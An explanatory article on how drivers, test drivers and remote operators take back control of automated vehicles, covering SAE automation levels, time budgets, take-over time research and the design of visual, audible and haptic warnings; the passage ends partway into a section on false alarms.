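# Interfaces and feedback for timely human intervention in automated vehicles

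## What does it mean for a person to intervene in an automated car?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do some or all of the driving for long stretches. Most such vehicles still rely on people to intervene, which means changing what the vehicle does, either by driving it or by giving its software information or advice. For example, someone in the driver's seat may have to take back the steering wheel, or a remote operator may have to tell a halted robotaxi (a taxi with no driver on board) that the object in its lane is only an empty bag. Much of the practical difficulty is timing, because a person who was not driving needs a while to understand the situation, and a car on a motorway travels about 30 metres every second.

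### Levels and roles

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary and defines six levels of driving automation. The levels differ in how they divide three tasks between the person and the system: controlling steering and speed, watching the road and responding to it, and performing the fallback, which is the response needed when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software perform the whole driving task, and SAE calls them an automated driving system (ADS).

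| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver has one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | ADS | ADS | Driver on call | Limited |
| 4, high automation | ADS | ADS | ADS | Limited |
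| 5, full automation | ADS | ADS | ADS | Unlimited |

A level applies to a feature rather than to a whole car, so the same car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. The level describes how the driver and the feature are meant to divide the work, even if people behave differently. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still the person expected to take over when needed.

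At Level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly and take over at once when necessary, because the system steers and controls speed but may miss a hazard and give no warning. If the driver does nothing, the car may keep going. Some Level 2 cars brake to a halt when the driver shows no sign of supervising, but the definition of the level does not require it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two such cases from early 2024, both involving Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in hands-free Level 2 mode. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), one car hit a stationary vehicle in San Antonio at 74.7 mph and the other hit two stationary vehicles in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph. The crashes killed three people. The data show that neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before either impact. The Philadelphia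 driver was impaired and speeding, which makes that case less clear-cut. In San Antonio, the in-car screen had distracted the driver, and moments earlier the driver of a car ahead had changed lanes in time to avoid the same stationary vehicle.

At Level 3 the ADS monitors the road, and the driver may look away. When the ADS cannot continue, it issues a take-over request, which tells the driver to resume driving. SAE expects the driver to be receptive, meaning able to notice the request without waiting for it, and to react unprompted to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. The ADS can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. If the driver does not respond, the car may have a backup function that stops it in its lane and turns on the hazard lights.

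SAE distinguishes that emergency stop from a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that a vehicle reaches to lower the risk of a crash when it cannot continue. A Level 4 ADS must be able to reach one without human help, for instance by pulling onto the hard shoulder. A Level 3 ADS may be able to do this where the shoulder is clear, but people cannot rely on it to do so. The difference matters on a fast road, since the vehicles that the two Fords struck were all stopped in live lanes. Even at Level 4, however, the definition allows a vehicle to stop in its lane if the failure or the surroundings leave no better option.

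A test driver sits behind the wheel of a vehicle whose ADS is still under development. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 testing rules, the test driver must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle's steering and braking, and how the ADS handles the driving task, and must be able to take over immediately. If the test driver misses a mistake, the only remaining protection is the software under test. The role is close to that of a Level 2 driver, but SAE classifies a feature by its design intent, so a Level 4 prototype counts as Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it.

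A remote assistant helps cars that have no driver on board, and may give only information or advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other companies described this work in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. In most accounts, the ADS detects that it is stuck or unsure, sends a request and stays in control while it waits. It can also reject the advice. If no answer comes, an Aurora truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway, while a car run by Motional, a robotaxi company, stays in a minimal risk condition until staff reach it. The companies are describing their own designs, and the letters give no figures for how often these work as intended.

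A remote driver, by contrast, steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle over a network, and so has to notice hazards as well as control the car. Of the seven companies, only Tesla reports allowing this, as a last resort. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph. If the remote driver's commands stop arriving, something on board has to stop the car. SAE's definition of a remote driver also covers a person who stands outside a car and holds down a button on the key while it parks. Letting go of the button stops the car, which is the safest response to a loss of input.

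### The steps of an intervention

An intervention that begins with a request has seven steps. The car's sensors or software detect a problem. The car gives an alert. The person perceives the alert, understands the situation, decides what to do and acts. Then the vehicle responds, which is a separate step because brakes take a moment to work. SAE's account of driving contains a similar sequence (detecting, recognising and classifying an object, preparing a response, carrying it out), but one driver or one system normally performs all of it. Automation splits the sequence between a machine and a person, and the alert connects the two parts.

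The steps of an intervention depend on the person's role. A Level 2 driver or a test driver often gets no alert, so detection and perception are a single step. With a remote assistant, the alert and the answer travel over a network, and the vehicle checks the advice against current sensor data as part of its response.

For the intervention to succeed, the steps must fit into the time budget, which is the time between the request and the moment when it is too late to act:

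alert + perception + understanding + decision + action + vehicle response < time budget

The left-hand side leaves out detection because it happens before the request, but every second the sensors need still uses up part of the budget before the person hears anything.

Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, sounds a takeover request when a stationary lorry is 300 metres ahead in its lane. If full braking slows the car by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. That leaves 225 metres, a time budget of 7.5 seconds, before full braking has to begin. If the alert takes 0.5 seconds, looking up 1, understanding the scene 2, deciding 1, moving a foot to the brake 1, and the brakes another 0.5, the total is 6 seconds and the car stops 45 metres short of the lorry.

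Now let the sensors pick out the lorry two seconds later, at 240 metres. The budget falls to 5.5 seconds. The driver is exactly as quick as before, and the car hits the lorry at about 48 km/h. Two extra seconds of confusion behind the wheel, after a request at 300 metres, would end in the same crash. (These figures are invented for the arithmetic; measured take-over times are a subject of their own.)

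### Four delays on one clock

People often quote one kind of delay as if it were another. Senator Markey asked the companies for the "latency" between a vehicle's request and the moment a human begins to deal with it. Waymo, the robotaxi company, replied that latency covers transmission only, and gave the total separately. Four terms keep the matter straight:

- Latency is the time data takes to pass between vehicle and person, either one-way or round-trip.
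- Response time runs from a car's request for remote help to the arrival of an answer, including any queue and the person's thinking.
- Take-over time runs from the take-over request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate control input.
- Intervention delay runs from the software's first mistake to the moment a person takes control.

All four fit on one timeline if the car in the example, with the lorry 300 metres away, alerts its driver and a remote assistant at the same instant. A real car need not do this, but the assumption makes the delays easy to compare. Suppose also that the software made its first mistake two seconds before the alerts, when it held its speed instead of starting to slow down.

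| Clock (seconds) | Event | What starts or ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Software makes its first mistake | Intervention delay starts |
| 2.00 | Car sends both requests | Take-over time, response time and time budget start |
| 2.15 | Request reaches the remote assistant | One-way latency of 0.15 s ends |
| 7.50 | Driver presses the brake | Take-over time ends at 5.5 s, intervention delay at 7.5 s |
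| 9.50 | Last moment for full braking to begin | Time budget ends at 7.5 s |
| 9.85 | Remote assistant sends an answer | Second one-way latency starts |
| 10.00 | Answer reaches the car | Response time ends at 8 s |

The remote answer takes 8 seconds and arrives half a second too late. The network accounts for only 0.3 of those 8 seconds, so the answer would be late even with a perfect connection. Network latency is also a small part of the delay in Waymo's real figures. Its median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from those abroad, while its average response time is "a matter of seconds". The company accordingly leaves collision avoidance to the ADS. Other disclosures are harder to use. Nuro, another developer of automated vehicles, puts its "total delay" at a few hundred milliseconds without saying whether that is one-way or round-trip, or whether it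 includes human thinking time.

Intervention delay is hard to measure because no signal marks its start. Someone usually has to judge afterwards when the software first went wrong. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give several reasons why human supervisors step in late. Supervisors may be distracted, or may not notice small errors until they have added up. As the software improves, supervisors also increasingly trust it to recover by itself, which can make them slower to intervene. In the paper's experiments, people supervising simulated cars intervened late without being prompted to, sometimes too late to prevent a crash.

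### Two feedback loops

An intervention is part of two loops that run at very different speeds. The real-time loop connects the person and the vehicle. Displays, sounds and the car's motion inform the person, who steers, brakes or sends an answer, then sees how the car responds and can make corrections. With a remote driver, this loop includes two delays, one in sending images to the driver and one in sending commands to the car.

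In the slower loop, the developer's engineers use logged interventions to retrain the policy, the learned rule by which driving software chooses an action in each situation, and the cars later drive with the new version. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes three kinds of data the policy can learn from: labels from an expert, help that the machine requested, and moments when a human took control. Motional reports that remote advice can also supply training data, in the form of path plans reviewed by its staff. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, a fall that the company credits to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. Because these figures are shares, the total number of requests may not have fallen.

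Records of interventions are ambiguous. The California DMV used to require companies to report every deactivation of the ADS during testing. It dropped that rule because the reports mixed routine and precautionary take-overs with real failures, and it now asks only for cases in which a system failure made the test driver step in. Software that learns from take-overs faces the same ambiguity, and human reaction time adds to it. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the recording around an intervention includes driving that nobody wanted.

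The same intervention can therefore succeed in the first loop but fail in the second. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that veers off its path until a supervisor takes control just before it hits a tree. Software trained on the recording learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. The robot can then drift again, and someone will have to intervene in time.

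## How long does a driver need to take back control?

The imaginary driver who met the lorry took 5.5 seconds to press the brake. Drivers in experiments take about half as long on average. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 mean take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one of the faster experiments, drivers who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no need to hurry.

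### What speeds drivers up or slows them down

Zhang and colleagues analysed the studies in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers who were or weren't holding a phone. Little else differs between the paired conditions, so the difference in take-over time is probably causal. Second, they correlated the features of all 520 conditions with mean take-over times, which uses more data but doesn't separate the effects of different factors. For example, take-over times were shorter for harder manoeuvres, apparently because experimenters mostly required them in emergencies. Third, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant and allows the typical take-over time to vary between studies.

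| Change in the situation | Difference within experiments | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time instead of little | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Device in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Second take-over instead of first | −1.00 s | Not in the model |

The model's baseline is 2.15 seconds, the estimated time for a driver to take back control after hearing an urgent request during a hands-free visual task. Its effects are proportional, so holding a device adds about 26%, which is 0.56 seconds in an emergency but 0.9 seconds when nothing is urgent. This may explain part of the gap between the two figures for handheld devices. The type of warning also matters, mainly because drivers respond more slowly to a purely visual one.

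*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reached a compatible result from 42 papers, sorting tasks by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. Tasks that occupied the eyes and mind lengthened take-over time, and those that also occupied the hands lengthened it more. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found no separate effect of manual tasks once their model accounted for holding a device, but most manual tasks in their data were also visual, so the two effects are hard to separate. In either case, watching a film on a fixed screen delays take-over by a few tenths of a second, and having to put down a phone may delay it by more than a second.

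Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. Many published averages therefore describe people who had already taken over a car a few minutes earlier. Someone who owns a reliable Level 3 car might go weeks without a takeover request, so an experiment's first trial is a better guide to how long they would need.

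Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference in take-over time between older and younger drivers, even though several studies compared drivers in their twenties with drivers of about 70. They suggest that older drivers react more slowly but are also more cautious, and so take over promptly even when they could wait. The evidence is still mixed. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on take-overs, describes one experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds to take over and younger ones took 3.61. In another experiment, age made no significant difference.

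### Why drivers with more time use more of it

The largest effect in the table is that drivers take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. A driver with four seconds brakes at once, while one with fifteen can check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking over. Part of the pattern may also be an artefact. Drivers who have not reacted by the time of the collision have no take-over time to record, so the average for a short budget leaves out the slowest drivers.

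The extra time that drivers use is only a fraction of the extra time they get. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It’s about time!*, cite an earlier review's estimate that each additional second of budget adds 0.27 seconds to the take-over time. The other 0.73 seconds remain for steering, braking and correcting mistakes. An experiment by Wu and colleagues, one of those in the review by Liang and colleagues, shows the margin growing:

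| Time budget | Mean take-over time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

This is why a slower take-over can be better. A longer time budget does not always make drivers much slower, though. In another experiment in the same review, drivers took 1.75 seconds with a 4-second budget and 1.79 seconds with a 7-second budget.

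Liang and colleagues propose that designers set this margin in advance. They call it the takeover buffer:

time budget = predicted take-over time + takeover buffer

One estimate of a suitable buffer comes from ten experiments, subtracting the typical take-over time from the time budget that the experimenters recommended. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, and the take-over time averaged 2.65 seconds. The six-second figure is a rough guide at best, because in eight of the ten cases the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, and the experimenters might have recommended longer budgets if they had tried them. In a separate experiment that tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the preset limit.

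Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, or resent having to drive a stretch that the car could have managed. Liang and colleagues therefore expect results to improve as the time budget grows, until it comfortably exceeds the take-over time, and then slowly get worse. This inverted U is still a hypothesis, and nobody knows where its peak lies. The peak probably varies with the driver, since older participants in one study preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

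Drivers in these experiments also have less time to respond than the stated time budget. Experimenters usually count up to the moment the car would reach the obstacle, but the driver must act before then to avoid it. A budget of seven seconds is common. In the lorry example, full braking had to begin 2.5 seconds before the car would reach the lorry, so a driver with seven seconds to collision who intends to stop has only 4.5 seconds to begin full braking.

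### What makes a take-over good

Researchers disagree about when a take-over time ends. Some measure until a sign of physical readiness, such as a hand returning to the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal through more than 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input because the time people take to get their hands and feet into position changes little between scenarios. This suggests that drivers get into position before they have worked out what is happening, since complicated scenes would otherwise lengthen that time.

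Drivers can make even a deliberate input before they have much situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a 2013 simulator experiment in which drivers had 5 or 7 seconds to respond. Compared with people who had been driving manually, they steered late, strayed out of their lane, or braked and swerved two to three times as hard. Their mean take-over times, 2.10 and 2.89 seconds, would seem acceptable if reported alone.

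Judging quality therefore means looking at what happens after the first input. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators in the literature and found no agreed standard. The main ones are:

- Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. Researchers usually report the lowest value after the take-over.
- Required deceleration is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. It is the braking needed to avoid contact if the vehicle ahead keeps its speed.
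- Peak deceleration and peak sideways acceleration show how harshly the driver braked or swerved.
- Time to line crossing is the distance to the edge of the lane divided by the speed at which the car is drifting towards it.
- Crash rate is the share of drivers who hit something.
- Ratings of workload and comfort come from the drivers themselves.

No single indicator is enough to judge the quality of a take-over. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second is 40 metres behind another at 20. The time to collision is 4 seconds and the required deceleration is 1.25 metres per second squared. If the driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the time to collision still falls at first, to about 3.9 seconds, because the gap shrinks faster than the closing speed does. Then it rises, and the cars never get closer than 15 metres. A driver can therefore respond well even if the time to collision dips briefly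 after the take-over. A high minimum time to collision can also mislead. Some researchers treat it as a mark of quality, while others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly.

Studies report how fast drivers took back control far more often than how well they drove. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) examined 36 simulator studies. All reported take-over times, but only nine reported the time to collision and eight reported the crash rate.

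### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Crashes come disproportionately from drivers who are much slower than average, so a designer who plans around the mean is planning for the wrong person. Measured take-over times bunch together at the fast end and trail off slowly at the other. A lognormal distribution has this shape. As an illustration, take one with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, both of which are ordinary values for these experiments. Its parameters are

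σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 ÷ 3)²) ≈ 0.223 and μ = ln 3 − σ² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.987

and each percentile is exp(μ + zσ), where z is 1.645 for the 95th and 2.326 for the 99th. Half the drivers act within 2.7 seconds. The 95th percentile is about 5.8 seconds and the 99th about 8.1, during which a car at 30 metres per second covers roughly 240 metres. If a fleet issued 10,000 requests a day, about 100 drivers would be slower than that.

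On this curve, 2% of drivers take longer than 7 seconds. About 14% take longer than 4.5 seconds, which is the time left to take over if a collision is 7 seconds away and the driver intends to stop. If the mean stays at 3 seconds but the standard deviation falls to 1 second, the 99th percentile drops to 6.1 seconds and only 0.3% of drivers need more than 7. These two groups would look the same in a study that reported only the mean.

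Many real drivers would hurry if they saw a lorry ahead, which would shorten the curve's tail. But the curve assumes that everyone responds eventually, and a driver who is asleep may not. Zhang and colleagues found that the means and standard deviations of take-over times rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so anything that slows the average driver probably slows the slowest ones by more. They also warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget, because the averages barely reflect the rare extreme cases that cause crashes. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study that found non-critical take-overs took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds and recommended publishing whole distributions.

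### Simulators and real cars

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Simulators let researchers repeat an emergency exactly without hurting anyone, but participants know they are safe, which may make them slower to act. The tasks can also be artificial. In most experiments Soares and colleagues reviewed, participants had to keep doing an assigned task, whereas a real driver can put a phone away when the traffic looks difficult.

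It is unclear whether simulator quality affects the results. Soares and colleagues found shorter take-over times and fewer crashes in simple experiments on basic simulators, but most of these experiments also gave drivers nothing else to do. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator quality in their model. Simulators are probably more reliable for identifying what slows drivers down than for measuring exactly how long they take to respond.

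Liang and colleagues calculated an average take-over time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs in real cars, reported by four vehicle manufacturers. That is less than half the 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found. The difference doesn't establish that simulators double the true figure, because the people in the manufacturers' cars were probably test drivers, who would already have been watching the road and ready to act.

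Another option is a Wizard-of-Oz car, in which a hidden person drives while the participant believes the car is automated. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (2023) used one with 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues had eight professional driving assessors think aloud while they supervised such a car in real traffic jams and responded to its requests. Thinking aloud gives some evidence of what a driver has understood, which pedal and steering data cannot. But eight experts don't represent the public well, and nobody can ethically stage a dangerous failure in real traffic.

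### Failures with and without a warning

Researchers can stage the failure on a test track with a soft obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues put 33 people in a Wizard-of-Oz car and let them read or use their phones. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside and exposed a stationary balloon car three seconds ahead. The take-over request had come either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach the balloon, so drivers had at least six seconds to look up, take the wheel and switch off the automation before the vehicle in front moved.

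No driver hit the balloon. Both groups took about the same time to look at the road, grasp the wheel and press the buttons that switched off the system. The 18-second group, which received the earlier request, then braked sooner, even before the vehicle in front swerved. A comparison group of 15 people, who had steered while adaptive cruise control managed the speed, responded slightly earlier than the 9-second group but later than the 18-second group. With enough notice, drivers who had been free to look away did at least as well as drivers who had been steering.

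An earlier experiment with the same scenario went very differently. Those participants had spent 30 minutes supervising a Level 2 system that worked almost perfectly, and no warning came before the obstacle appeared. About a third of them crashed. They said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and so had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to. (How a car might detect this kind of inattention is a separate problem.)

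The contrast supports early requests but does not isolate their effect, because the two experiments differed in the driver's role as well as in the warning. The drivers who avoided the balloon were also all Volvo employees whom the researchers had told to be ready for requests, and no crashes among 33 people is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 9%. Averages from other experiments make silent failures look much milder, but they leave out drivers who never reacted, who are the main danger when a system fails silently. In the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, drivers with a request were on average only 0.58 seconds faster than drivers without one.

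Some takeover requests give drivers almost no warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that their steering systems could not handle. One car asked the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The shortest of the 520 mean takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds. A driver who waited for the request would therefore already be out of the lane, though a quick one might still recover before a crash.

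The largest body of recent road data also comes from Level 2 cars. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 take-overs by 364 people in everyday driving, and studied 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another vehicle. In 65.6% of those with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. The typical lead was 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake often switches the system off, so this is weak evidence of how alert the drivers were. The recordings also cannot provide take-over times in the usual sense, measured from a request, because many of these take-overs had no request.

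A conflict often continues after the driver steps in. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision then fell below its lowest value in the previous five seconds. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. The typical conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and Wang and Zhou estimate that a quarter lasted longer than five seconds. Some of the drop in time to collision is harmless and occurs whenever a driver brakes. Even so, a time budget that ends at the driver's first input would leave out the most dangerous seconds.

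The data have gaps that a larger sample would not fill. The cameras faced the road, so the recordings don't show where the drivers were looking. They also don't show what the cars would have done if the drivers had not intervened. And because the data include only take-overs, they would miss cases like the two Ford drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia, who never intervened.

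## Which warnings and controls help a driver take over well?

An early take-over request helps only if the driver notices it, understands it and can then take control easily. The car can warn the driver by sight, sound or touch. How the driver has to switch the automation off can matter as much as the warning. In one simulator emergency, drivers who had to press a button took more than twice as long as drivers who could simply brake.

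### Signals for the eyes, ears and skin

A visual request is usually an icon or a line of text on the dashboard, a central screen or a head-up display, which shows information on the windscreen in the driver's line of sight. It can show details, such as which lane is closed, but the driver has to be looking towards it. Sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking, though loud music may drown it out, and it is of little use to some drivers with hearing loss. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) considers combined signals for this group. A haptic signal is one the driver feels, usually as a vibration in the seat or steering wheel. The driver can notice it without looking or listening, but cannot tell from the vibration alone what it means.

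Designers combine signals so that a driver who misses one may still notice another. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating cues, cites a 2015 experiment that tested every combination of three types of signal. Drivers took over faster after urgent combined requests and less well after purely visual ones.

Wang, Wang and Cui (2025), in *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles*, tested what happens when one of three takeover signals is missing. Thirty people watched a popular television series in a simulator while the car drove itself at 50 km/h. Each person received four takeover requests, all 7 seconds before a collision but with different combinations of signals. The signals were a red pop-up on the dashboard, a voice telling the driver to take over immediately, and vibration from a massage cushion.

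| Signals | Time to look up and start to act | Further time to grip the wheel and brake | Failed take-overs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, voice and vibration | 0.99 s | 2.07 s | 1 of 29 |
| Visual and voice | 1.43 s | 2.12 s | 2 of 28 |
| Voice and vibration | 1.54 s | 2.01 s | 2 of 29 |
| Visual and vibration | 2.82 s | 3.51 s | 8 of 28 |

Removing the voice did far more harm than removing either of the other signals, even though drivers were also listening to the television series. Adding vibration to the pop-up and the voice shortened reaction time by about 0.4 seconds, but that difference could be due to chance. The voice told drivers what to do, which a beep would not, so the result may not apply to sound in general. Wang and colleagues excluded six trials in which people had misunderstood the task. Some of those people had failed to take over, so the failure rates may be slightly too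 low.

The position of a visual signal matters most for drivers who are absorbed in something else. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) showed 29 people in a simulator a warning icon either on a simulated head-up display or on a tablet 30 cm to the right of the steering wheel. When drivers responded, they were almost equally fast, taking 2.59 seconds with the head-up display and 2.78 with the tablet. But they missed only 3 of 116 requests on the head-up display, against 15 of 116 on the tablet. If each missed request counts as 7 seconds, the full time available, the gap in average response time grows from 0.19 to 0.62 seconds. Of the 18 missed requests, 14 came from the roughly half of drivers who spent less time looking at the road.

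### What the pooled results compare

Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 51 studies and estimated that head-up displays shorten take-over time by 14.8% and alerts shorten it by 64.7%. These percentages don't apply directly to an ordinary take-over time of about 3 seconds, because the model behind them works in seconds. Its formula, which Sekadakis gives in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, subtracts 0.93 seconds for a head-up display and 4.08 seconds for an alert. Dividing either figure by its percentage gives about 6.3 seconds, so the percentages appear to be shares of a 6.3-second take-over, which is more than twice the average that Zhang and colleagues found.

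The formula predicts that a group of drivers with an average age of 30 would take over in about 7.0 seconds without an alert and 2.9 seconds with one. This assumes a Level 3 car, a 7-second time budget, two lanes in each direction, no urgency, and free-flowing traffic that counts as zero in the formula.

An alert probably makes less difference than this to a driver who is going to respond anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that a request saved only about 0.6 seconds among drivers who reacted. The model compares experiments that may also differ in the road, the drivers' task or the definition of take-over time, and it can adjust only for the differences it includes. Another reason for caution is that urgent requests were associated with take-over times about 37% longer in the model, whereas Zhang and colleagues found shorter times in urgent situations.

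A better interface may lengthen part of the take-over. Sekadakis compared a basic interface with HADRIAN, which combined visual, audible and haptic signals and adapted its feedback to the driver. Drivers using HADRIAN noticed the take-over request sooner but took longer to take over after that, and they had fewer near-collisions.

The broadest evidence on haptic signals comes from *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 experiments. Drivers generally responded faster to haptic requests than to visual ones, especially when a task kept their eyes busy. Combining haptic signals with others could make drivers faster still. However, Lan's 2025 thesis, *Investigating the effect of haptic feedback-based takeover request in supporting takeover performance*, which contains an earlier version of the analysis, ranked haptic signals alone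 above combined ones. The benefit of combining signals is therefore less certain than the disadvantage of using only visual ones.

People often responded faster to signals on the hand than to signals through the seat, though this depended on the context. At Level 3, drivers often won't be holding the steering wheel and so won't feel it vibrate, which means the signal might have to come from a watch or a phone. *Exploring the impact of haptic feedback locations* also tested signals on the face, and in simple reaction tests its 32 participants responded faster to these than to signals on the hand. They took over sooner after ordinary vibration than after ultrasound, which can create a sensation on the skin without touching it.

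### From early notice to alarm

A car can sometimes predict that a take-over is likely before it can tell whether one is necessary, for example when a parked lorry hides the pavement beside a zebra crossing. *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examines early notices in this situation, using data from 37 people who played games on a tablet in a driving simulator. Twelve seconds before each of five crossings, a gong sounded and a voice asked them to monitor the road. At two of the crossings, pedestrians stepped out 7 seconds later and the car issued an urgent take-over request, with 5 seconds left to act. An earlier analysis of the experiment found that drivers responded to the urgent request faster, and kept a longer minimum time to collision, when they had received the notice first.

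All the drivers looked up after the notice, on average within 0.7 seconds. Those who moved their hands closer to the wheel began after 2.1 seconds, and those who moved a foot closer to the brake began after 3.2 seconds. Making these movements in advance saves much of a 5-second time budget. But drivers prepared less when earlier notices had not required a takeover. At the third crossing, all four drivers who had needed to take over at both previous crossings had a foot ready, compared with none of the four who had met no pedestrians. These groups are tiny, but the pattern is plausible.

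An escalating request becomes more insistent if the driver does not respond. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes one for drivers who may have been asleep. The car raises the reclined backrest, displays a red steering wheel and announces that the automation will switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounds every 5 seconds and becomes continuous after 25 seconds. At 30 seconds, the car sounds an alarm and stops.

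A short time budget leaves less time for a gentle first warning. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the pop-up grew larger after 2 seconds unless the driver had braked or clearly changed speed. Even the fastest group needed about 3 seconds to finish taking over, so many drivers were probably already responding when the pop-up grew. A glance at the road or a hand on the wheel would be an earlier sign that the first warning had worked. Escalation may also improve comfort more than safety. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which staged alerts improved drivers' experience but did not significantly change how well they took over.

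A direction cue, such as an arrow or a vibration on one side of the seat, points to the hazard or to a safe way around it. Drivers need to know which, since a buzz on the left could mean danger on the left or a free lane there. *Effects of directional takeover request interfaces on drivers’ gaze behaviour during transitions*, a meta-analysis, found that these cues drew drivers' eyes to hazards and reduced mental effort. Visual cues also made drivers look at the display more often and for longer, which left less time for watching the road. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took over faster after a steady vibration than after a moving pattern. *Design and Development of a Tactile Takeover Warning System* proposes a seat whose vibrations indicate direction and become more urgent as the time to collision falls.

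Stating the reason for a take-over request, such as "right lane closed", can save the driver from searching for the problem. Wang and colleagues cite research in which extra information shortened take-over times, but warn that too much can slow drivers down. A spoken sentence of eight words lasts about 3 seconds. If only 5 seconds remain, the car should give the instruction first and show the explanation on the display.

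Wording and tone also affect how urgent a request seems. According to research cited in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, people find "Danger, take over" more urgent than "Please take over", and fast speech more urgent than slow speech. But greater urgency does not always produce a faster response. In an experiment described by Gomaa and colleagues, drivers responded quickly to urgent signals on straight roads, but on bends they responded more slowly to urgent signals than to non-urgent ones.

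A car could adapt these choices to the driver's response. It might raise the volume while the driver keeps reading, then stop the alarm once the driver looks up and takes the wheel. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* points out that almost all the experiments it reviewed issued a one-time request, so the evidence for such designs is thin. Gomaa and colleagues propose rules for adapting requests, but they derived the rules from experiments with fixed requests, and one rule conflicts with their data. They recommend a head-down display for hazards in simple surroundings, yet in those conditions drivers responded about 0.75 seconds faster with the head-up display, counting missed requests as 7 seconds.

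### False alarms and missed dangers

Suppose a system catches one real need for a take-over every 1,000 km and raises one false alarm every 200 km. Over 1,000 km, the driver receives one real request and five false ones:

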